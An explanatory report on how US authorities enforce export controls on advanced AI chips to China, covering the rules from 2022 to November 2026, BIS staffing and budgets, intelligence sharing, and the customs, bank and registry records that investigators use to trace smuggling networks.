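# How Intelligence Supports the Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls

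## What the chip controls forbid and who enforces them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling the most capable AI accelerators to China. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models; Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 are the best-known examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and enforces the controls. Their stated purpose is to keep the computing power away from military and intelligence work such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. Chinese buyers still want the chips, and some get them through front companies and third countries.

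### Which goods and which destinations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips. Each good has a classification number, and the licence requirement depends on that number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. A server that would otherwise fall under a less restrictive classification gets a ".z" ending if it contains a controlled chip. Chips therefore remain controlled when they are built into finished machines, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) lists such servers alongside the chips.

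The controls also apply after the first sale. Shipping a server from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to a new user inside the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either may require its own licence. Another provision extends the EAR to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan.

China is in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts their number at more than 20. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau separately.

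### How the rules developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers built from them and the equipment for making them. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended that rule to cover more products and countries, a change summarized by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The revision also covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market in response to the 2022 limits.

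The 2023 revision also introduced a headquarters test, which matters more for enforcement than any performance figure. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the buyer itself was located elsewhere. Without this test, a Chinese firm could set up a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and order the same servers there without a licence.

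The AI Diffusion Rule later made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have sorted all countries into three tiers, from free access for close allies to near-certain refusal for China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a different part of the EAR, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained, and exporters were unsure whether the test had lapsed too. BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the requirement had applied throughout and that the policy of non-enforcement covered only sales with no D:5 or Macau company behind them.

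A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023". In practice, sellers cannot "rely solely on the recipient's physical location", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The year of doubt may still hinder criminal prosecutions, because criminal liability depends on intent and someone who sold to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia in late 2025 can plausibly claim to have misunderstood the law.

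### The H200 exception

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its restrictions on subsidiaries abroad, the White House loosened those on sales to China itself. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal change, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on.

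The conditions are demanding. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The applicant must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and must name anyone from China, Russia, Iran or several other countries who will use the machines remotely. BIS relies on the applicant's word for much of this, but reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses.

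The exception covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants an H200 for its data centre in Singapore, the presumption of denial still applies.

Congress published the results in November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips of this class, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) lists some of the recipients: 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling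 fronts" for some sales. This allegation is not a criminal charge, and Nvidia maintains that its shipments under the programme were legal and authorised.

US approval of a chip sale does not guarantee delivery. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the Chinese government was also restricting imports by deciding on them one by one, and that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments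 had stopped but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China now has some lawful H200s, so finding one in a Chinese data centre no longer proves to investigators that it was smuggled.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it came into force three days later. The rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the authorised one. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports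 the transaction. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Its larger novelty concerns remote access to computing power. A Chinese company can train a model by renting time on chips that someone else owns in another country. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia servers and rent them to a customer in Beijing. BIS had narrowed this somewhat in May 2025, when it warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that the customer's model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

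The new rule drops the need to show such a military purpose. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted across linked sites as well as within one building. At the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 per chip, just over 570 chips reach that threshold, a small cluster by industry standards. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers needs a licence at that point, and one that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals "contestable",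 so courts may have to decide the status of deals made before November.

### Who does what

BIS employs its own investigators and can fine companies. It also keeps the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled US goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Justice Department brings criminal cases. The FBI investigates export crimes, particularly where a foreign government may be involved, and Homeland Security Investigations investigates cross-border smuggling. The Treasury imposes financial sanctions, which can cut a foreign company off from the dollar. The intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, collect and analyse secret information from abroad and pass some of it on. BIS is not an intelligence agency and has little capacity of its own for such work.

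An export violation can lead to both civil and criminal penalties, or to civil penalties alone. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes both outcomes. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and settled with BIS, paying a combined $140 million. The German manufacturer Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute because the company had come forward voluntarily.

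The agencies that share this work sometimes clash. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, an unusual thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that his department wanted controls on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possible diversion, but that Commerce was in charge.

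### Finding the real buyer

All these rules share a weakness, which is that smugglers can avoid the licence requirement by lying. The seller works out whether a sale needs a licence, largely from what the buyer discloses about its owners, its location and its plans for the machines. Before November 2026, if a shell company (one with little or no real business, used here to hide who is buying) had claimed to be a Thai cloud provider with Thai owners, an honest seller would have concluded that the sale needed no licence, and BIS would have had no application to review.

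The new requirement for five countries helps somewhat, because a sale to that Thai company now produces either an application or a report. But the application can contain the same lies, and the exemption for American-owned firms gives a shell company a reason to pose as one. A smuggler can also move to a sixth country. BIS seems to expect this, because in the rule it allows for adding countries and threatens trade penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

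The EAR put some of the burden on sellers. They may not go ahead with a sale if they have "knowledge" of a violation, which includes awareness of a high probability of one, and they may not "self-blind" by avoiding questions. In the Cadence case, one customer, the Central South CAD Center, was by BIS's account an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was already on the Entity List. BIS held that Cadence had "reason to know" this, and some exports to a related company went ahead after Cadence's own lawyers had spotted the connection. A well-built shell company would give a seller few such warning signs.

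Ownership complicates enforcement further because the Entity List identifies companies by name. A September 2025 rule would have extended each listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November during trade negotiations with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's new subsidiary is not automatically on the list. The headquarters test still covers advanced chip sales to the subsidiary if its parent is Chinese, but someone has to find out who the parent is.

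### Intelligence and evidence

Enforcing the chip controls can require both intelligence and evidence. Intelligence is information that guides a decision, and it may be secret, partial or only probably true. Evidence is information that can be used in court, where the defence can challenge it.

Suppose an intercepted message suggests that a reseller in Malaysia is passing its servers on to a company in Shenzhen. BIS could refuse the reseller's next licence on that basis. It could also seek to put the reseller on the Entity List, since a listing does not require a violation of the EAR, according to the bureau's 2025 policy statement. A prosecutor, however, has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person wilfully broke the rules. The message may be unusable as evidence, because the agency that intercepted it may be unwilling to reveal how it did so. Investigators then have to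 treat the message as a tip and look for a bank transfer, a shipping record or a witness to present to a jury.

BIS's fines require proof of a violation but not of bad intent. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments from South Korea. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff had cleared the shipments by applying the wrong legal test.

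An invoice that agents seize under a warrant may help convict one smuggler, and the addresses on it may lead BIS to the next shell company.

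## The Bureau of Industry and Security's intelligence capacity

The agents who seize such an invoice and the analysts who look up the addresses on it work in different offices of Export Enforcement, the enforcement arm of BIS. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony that the bureau's head gave Congress in July, puts Export Enforcement at 299 positions for fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. Its staff police everything that the EAR cover, including some firearms and the goods that Russia wants for its war in Ukraine. The public figures do not show how many of them work on AI chips.

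Most of those figures come from budget requests and testimony, which officials write to persuade Congress to enlarge the bureau. The main independent check is *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

### Agents

The Office of Export Enforcement employs the bureau's criminal investigators, called special agents. It had about 150 of them in mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Some worked from nine field offices and three smaller ones, and others were on loan to the FBI in 14 cities and to Pentagon or Homeland Security investigators in four more, an average of about five agents at each of the 30 locations.

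The agents get leads from whistleblowers, cargo held at ports and end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that it is real and that the goods are where they should be. The agents build criminal cases for prosecutors and civil cases for the bureau's lawyers, but more often they stop a shipment. In fiscal 2024, BIS counted more than 700 detentions of goods, worth over $313 million, and more than 2,600 seizures. It brought nearly 70 administrative actions that year, 42 of which barred people with existing convictions from exporting.

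BIS field agents have heavy caseloads. The bureau's budget request gives an average of 23 cases per agent in one passage and 26 cases plus 19 leads in another. According to BIS, FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar export work handle between six and ten. "Case" has no standard definition, and BIS has an interest in showing that its agents are busier, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the bureau's figures are discounted considerably.

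Agents also depend on engineers elsewhere in BIS, who determine whether a seized item needed a licence and testify about it in court. BIS had 33 technical staff for this work in 2025. If it hired more agents but no more engineers, the agents' cases would have to wait for an engineer.

### Analysts

The Office of Enforcement Analysis studies foreign companies and proposes some for blacklisting. It uses "all-source" information, which can range from intercepted calls to company registers.

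The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long centred its intelligence work on a small division, the *Strategic Intelligence Division (SID)*, which it described on a 2013 web page. The division acts as secretariat for the Information Triage Unit, an interagency body that the Obama administration created as part of its export control reforms. It tells licensing officials what the government knows about a foreign buyer, so they can judge whether that buyer is likely to divert the goods. It also supports investigations and reviews companies on the Entity List.

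BIS assesses foreign parties in Bona Fides Information Reports, which estimate the risk of dealing with them in a proposed transaction. Much of this work supports decisions on licence applications, through which analysts may never learn of a smuggler who doesn't apply.

BIS gives no separate headcount for the Office of Enforcement Analysis or the Information Triage Unit, but published totals set a rough upper limit. Export Enforcement had 247 positions in fiscal 2024. About 150 were agents, which leaves roughly 100 for analysts, managers, support staff and a third office that enforces rules against joining foreign boycotts. There are therefore probably dozens of analysts. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law-firm commentary on the latest budget request, reports that BIS now wants 57 more, an increase that could nearly double the office.

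### Officers abroad

Export Control Officers are BIS staff posted to foreign cities to carry out end-use checks across a region. BIS uses their findings to make licensing decisions and to maintain the Entity List and the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

In mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries it singled out as diversion risks in November 2026, only Singapore had a resident officer in mid-2025. Agents from the United States cover some of the countries without one. The officers and agents together completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, compared with 1,509 in 2023 and 1,033 in 2013. These totals include checks on goods of every kind.

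By July 2026 Kessler was putting the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25. That would mean the number had doubled in about a year, but the figure may count posts Congress has funded rather than people who have already moved.

### Working with classified material

A BIS analyst can read an intelligence report only with a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and a work-related reason to see that report. The analyst also needs a room that meets government standards against eavesdropping and a computer on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. Without the room and the computer, even a cleared analyst has to read the report in another building and cannot copy its contents into an ordinary case file afterwards.

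Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025) that BIS needs additional secure facilities and classified workstations before it can host a permanent intelligence staff. He does not say how many it has, and BIS does not publish the numbers.

The bureau's data systems make matters worse. BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State through a classified one that the Pentagon runs. It keeps the Bona Fides reports on a separate classified website that only a few people at the other departments can open.

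Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know when a report on a buyer exists, so they may not look for it. A department could therefore approve a sale to a front company that BIS analysts had already flagged. Officials at the reviewing departments also said they have sometimes recommended refusing an application just to trigger the formal dispute process, because everyone involved receives more information at that stage.

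BIS acknowledged to GAO that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising its computers. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to give the other departments better access.

### How intelligence reaches the bureau

BIS is not part of the intelligence community, so it depends on what the intelligence agencies choose to send. Chung describes this supply as ad hoc, consisting of individual reports delivered by email, by telephone or in "readbooks" (folders of material for officials), along with assessments of past violations. Intelligence staff join the temporary teams that investigators form around particular companies, but the cooperation ends with the case.

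In a system like this, a warning reaches only the people included on the email. One official may read in a briefing book that a Hong Kong trading company is a front, while the licensing officer who handles an application from its sister company a month later has never heard of either company. Chung complains that nobody has the ongoing job of connecting the warning to the application.

This account is Chung's alone, written to argue for placing intelligence officers inside BIS, and outsiders cannot check it because the reports are classified. GAO's audit lends it some support. The auditors found information about foreign buyers similarly scattered, but they studied how BIS shares information with other departments, not how intelligence agencies share it with BIS.

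### The comparison with the Treasury

The Treasury has had its own intelligence office, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, since 2004. The office is part of the intelligence community, so Treasury officials building a sanctions case can turn to colleagues who have routine access to classified reporting and a say in what other agencies collect. BIS officials have to ask another agency for this help when they build an Entity List case.

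Chung thinks BIS should follow the Treasury's example on chips. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury quickly developed its own ability to collect information and pick targets, and used it to disrupt terrorist financing.

The comparison has limits. Banks must by law report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but BIS gets no comparable reports from the resellers and freight companies that smuggled chips pass through. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports, and according to Chung, officials on that side regularly object that broad restrictions will hurt American companies. An intelligence office would give BIS better information for these disputes but would not end them.

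### Budgets from 2025 to 2027

On 24 March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, or 10.5% of its budget. Congress had labelled the money as emergency funding, and the budget office agreed to release only some of the funds with that label. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Appropriations Committee both objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, argued that the law allowed the administration to release either all of the emergency money or none of it. Six Democratic senators called the freeze "illegal and reckless".

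Less than three months later the same administration asked Congress to give BIS $303 million for fiscal 2026, which it described as the largest increase in the bureau's history. The request included 193 more agents and 18 more officers abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Kessler defended it at a hearing in June while other agencies faced steep cuts.

Congress provided BIS with $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. President Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026, as the committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) reports. The funding was a 23% increase, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. If the administration never released the $20 million, the increase over what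 BIS could spend in 2025 was about 37%.

BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases (which Mondaq counts as analysts), and 38 engineers, who belong to another part of BIS. Kessler also cited 40 overseas officials. The agents, the 57 posts and the overseas officials add up to 387, slightly more than the 370 new enforcement positions in the request, so some of the overseas officials are presumably among the 290 agents.

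| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Export Enforcement budget | Export Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191m | $86m | 247 |
| 2025 | $191m, with $20m withheld | $87m | not published |
| 2026 | $235m ($303m requested) | $122m | 299 (473 requested) |
| 2027 | $450m requested | $301m requested | 669 requested |

Congress has not settled the 2027 figure. The House Appropriations Committee's bill includes the full $450 million, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. Members approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, includes $414 million.

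Neither bill is law. A temporary measure funds the government until 11 December 2026, and Congress will most likely pass another that lasts until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Such measures normally keep agencies' funding at existing levels. Unless lawmakers add an exception, BIS will probably not have the money for the new agents for much of fiscal 2027.

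### Fines and contact with companies

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In February, Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, had compared the unit's $87 million budget for fiscal 2025 with $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026).

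In fiscal 2024, by contrast, the unit cost $86 million and brought in about $30 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution. Nearly half of the 2025 penalties came from the Cadence settlement, and in a year without one like it, the unit may well bring in less than it costs. Large fines also come from established companies with money and a reputation to protect. Shell companies lack both, so agents who spent all their time on chip smugglers might bring in less.

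The emphasis on penalties may also reduce the information BIS receives. In its 2026 budget request, the bureau wrote that enforcement depends especially on help from American industry and universities. Sellers see suspicious orders before the government does, for example when a new customer wants hundreds of servers but has no building to put them in. Yet the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from September, said that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose.

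Peters promised in February that more staff would mean more outreach, but the Mondaq commentary found that the 2027 request included nothing for expanding outreach or guidance. Heavier fines give companies a reason to screen their customers carefully. They may also lead a company with doubts about an old sale to call its lawyers before it calls BIS, although the bureau still rewards companies that come forward.

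### Whether the bureau is too small

Kessler told Congress in July that "BIS's enforcement unit should be orders of magnitude larger." Taken literally, even one order of magnitude would mean about 3,000 positions, while the request was for 669. But people who say BIS is too small may mean that it lacks money, that it has poor access to intelligence, or that other parts of the government give export enforcement low priority, and hiring more agents would solve only some of these problems.

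BIS's best-documented shortage is money. Its budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but rose only about 50 percent after inflation. Of the 182 positions BIS added over those years, 104 went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. Export Enforcement gained 76 positions in the same period, during which the United States imposed sweeping new controls on Russia and China.

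Still, BIS has not shown how many people it needs. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016. GAO also asked for the model behind the bureau's staffing estimates, but BIS did not supply it. In its 2026 request, BIS stated that 193 more agents would cut the average load to between six and ten cases. Dividing the existing cases among the larger force gives about ten each, and the average would be higher if the new agents opened cases of their own. BIS also had trouble filling its existing positions, with 52 of 585 vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

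Penalties rose about seventeenfold between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while the enforcement budget barely changed. Part of the increase was due to timing, since a case like Cadence takes years to build. The increase still suggests that results depend on which cases the bureau pursues as well as on how many agents it has.

Hiring more agents does not give BIS more access to classified intelligence. An extra agent in Los Angeles can work through a backlog of known cases, but will not learn any sooner that a company in Kuala Lumpur is a front if the report is on a classified network the agent cannot use. More funding could pay for secure rooms and classified computers, but when BIS justified its $106 million enforcement increase for 2026, it wrote about agents and overseas officers and mentioned neither. Funding also cannot make other agencies willing to share what they know, so some proposals would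 have those agencies lend staff to BIS.

The evidence that intelligence agencies give export enforcement low priority is the thinnest, because it rests largely on Chung's judgement. He calls the bureau's intelligence units both scarce and underused, and a lack of staff cannot explain the underuse. He thinks the intelligence agencies treat export enforcement as a secondary task and report on it only sporadically. They are also wary of it because the United States forbids its spies to steal secrets for the benefit of American companies, and collecting information on foreign technology firms can come close to breaking that rule.

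The White House could change this by moving export enforcement up the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the list that guides what intelligence agencies collect. The list is classified, so the public cannot tell whether chip smuggling has moved up it since Chung wrote in September 2025.

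## How leads are gathered and linked into a smuggling network

Secret reporting is only one way BIS learns about smugglers. To get AI chips to China, someone has to register a company, order the chips, pay for them and ship them, and each step leaves a record with a different organization. The bank that processes the payment may know little about the goods, and the freight company may not know who paid for them, so analysts find a smuggling network by comparing these records.

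BIS does not publish its methods in detail, so outsiders have to piece them together from official guidance, testimony to Congress and details of individual cases. For example, in a joint statement about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) traced the case to "proactive monitoring" that turned up suspicious activity in 2024, but they did not describe the monitoring. The authorities had filed no charges by 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

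### Export declarations and customs records

When goods leave the United States, the exporter usually has to file an electronic declaration naming the buyer, the destination, the value and the type of goods. Agents can search these filings for oddities, such as a company that has never bought a server suddenly ordering hundreds. But exporters supply the information themselves, and smugglers will falsify it. Cyril Buyanovsky, who owned a Kansas trading company, pleaded guilty in December 2023 over a scheme to sell avionics to Russia using false export forms. *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (Kurland, 2024), Senate subcommittee testimony by the senior career official in Export Enforcement, describes the case. In a chip case involving Hao Global, officials alleged that the sellers had falsified shipping papers to misclassify Nvidia chips and hide their destinations, according to Newsio.

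Many AI chips also never appear in American export declarations. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and a manufacturer there may build them into servers and ship them straight to Malaysia. The EAR still apply, but nobody files an American declaration because the goods never pass through the United States.

Foreign import records fill part of this gap. In November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia, five months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysia's trade records, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Import records can therefore reveal deliveries that an investigator would not expect from what the seller says. They do not prove smuggling, since the chips may have stayed in Malaysia and another supplier may have sold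 them lawfully.

Import records also don't show where the chips went next. Once servers clear customs, a lorry can take them to another warehouse in the same country without any customs filing. If a smuggler then exports them as ordinary computer parts, the export record will be false too. This mislabelling is easier because an AI server and an ordinary one may share a customs code.

### Sellers' records

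Sellers keep invoices, delivery addresses and serial numbers, and BIS can demand these with an administrative subpoena, which does not require a criminal case. In May 2025, BIS investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers that an American authority he did not identify had already asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024.

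Indirect sales are harder to trace. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may sell to distributors, so each company in the chain may know only its own customer. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through such partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, Stanciuc reports. Whatever the cause, investigators who relied on that count would have looked for too few chips.

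Warranty records can show where a machine is long after the sale. If a company in Shenzhen requests a repair to a server that the manufacturer sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, the serial number shows that the server was diverted. Some smugglers have changed the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems, according to a Reuters report relayed in TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Their customers can also give up the warranty and pay an independent repairer. But a large data centre that never requests spare parts is unusual, so the lack of requests is also a clue.

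### Bank reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a customer is using them to evade export controls. FinCEN confirmed in 2023 that BIS uses these reports in its investigations. That November, the two agencies gave banks a code, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, to include in any report about export-control evasion unrelated to Russia, so that analysts could find those reports.

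*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a joint notice from the two agencies, names AI chips among the goods that deserve scrutiny and lists warning signs for banks. One is a buyer who pays far more than the market price. Another is a payer who was due to pay from a country of concern but reroutes the payment at the last minute through a different country or company. A third is a customer who shares an owner or address with a company on the Entity List.

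Two earlier alerts about Russia led banks to report nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice Emphasizing That Financial Institutions Should Monitor*. No comparable figure for AI chips appears to be public.

How much a bank knows about a deal depends on its role. A bank that issues a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay the seller once the right documents arrive, may hold the export papers and a certificate of how the buyer will use the goods. In other deals, it may have only a wire transfer or a SWIFT message naming the parties, two of the records listed in Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert Highlighting Risks*, and neither has to mention chips. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings for Evasion* (2023) argues that exporters are better placed than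 banks to spot some warning signs, because an exporter can ask whether its own customer is a front.

Many front companies keep their accounts outside the United States. Hayes, a lawyer at Steptoe, describes a pattern in which a front company buying on Russia's behalf pays its suppliers from a non-Russian account. The money may pass through a correspondent account, which one bank holds at another to move funds across borders. Dollar payments usually pass through an American bank in this way, and that bank must report anything suspicious, but a yuan transfer between two Hong Kong accounts may not involve an American bank at all.

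A bank mainly sees its own customers' transactions, so if a front company collects money at one bank and pays its supplier from another, each bank may see only one of the payments. In June 2026 FinCEN encouraged banks to share information with each other about financial crimes, including sanctions evasion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026).

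FinCEN can also combine the reports itself. In an operation focused on money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border, it analysed more than a million reports of cash transactions and about 87,000 suspicious activity reports, according to Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*. The same technique could help find chip buyers, although the cash reports would probably add little because few people buy server clusters with cash.

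A bank report is a lead. The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN or law enforcement on request, and those documents can become evidence.

### Company registries

A company registry typically lists each company's date of incorporation, registered address and directors, and in some countries its shareholders. Analysts can search many registries cheaply without alerting the company. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that sellers check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began.

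Many registrars check little of what companies file. The listed director may be a nominee, someone who lends their name for a fee and knows little about the business. The shareholder may be another company, registered in a place that keeps owners' names private. Registry records are therefore better evidence that two companies have something in common than of who controls either one.

### Tips, disclosures and foreign governments

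People can supply proof of intent, which paperwork rarely contains. A warehouse worker, for example, may have heard the manager order staff to relabel boxes. But the worker may also have a grudge, and a company that reports a competitor has something to gain, so investigators look for documents that support their accounts.

Companies also report their own violations in return for lower penalties. An honest distributor that discovers it has supplied a smuggler may hand over that customer's orders, contacts and payment details. Chung warns that companies may disclose less if they suspect that BIS passes their commercial secrets to intelligence agencies.

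Foreign governments hold customs, tax and police records that American agencies cannot demand. In January 2024 Kurland listed BIS's arrangements with foreign partners, including a data-sharing arrangement with the European Union's anti-fraud office, which can see customs data from all 27 member states. BIS had also placed an analyst with Canada's border agency and set up exchanges with Australia, Britain, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, among others. None of the arrangements he listed included any of the five countries that BIS later singled out for diversion risk.

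These governments may still help with individual cases, as Singapore did when its officers joined BIS agents on a visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Chung, some countries prefer to share information about chip smuggling through intelligence channels because they fear political or economic consequences if they cooperate openly.

### Secret collection

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and photograph sites from satellites. Chung writes that they can map smuggling routes, expose shell companies and follow suspected Chinese users with ties to the security services, none of which BIS can do alone. An intercepted conversation may reveal the real customer when all the registry entries and invoices name someone else.

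The public cannot tell how much of this work concerns chips. Secret reports can also be wrong, since an informant may exaggerate and an intercepted message may refer to a deal that never happened. These errors are harder to correct because secrecy may prevent BIS from showing the report to the seller whose files would confirm or disprove it.

### Matching the records

An analyst usually starts with one lead, such as a suspicious order or payment, and searches other records for the same company name, address, telephone number, director, bank account or freight agent. Each match may reveal another company, and the analyst then repeats the search for that one.

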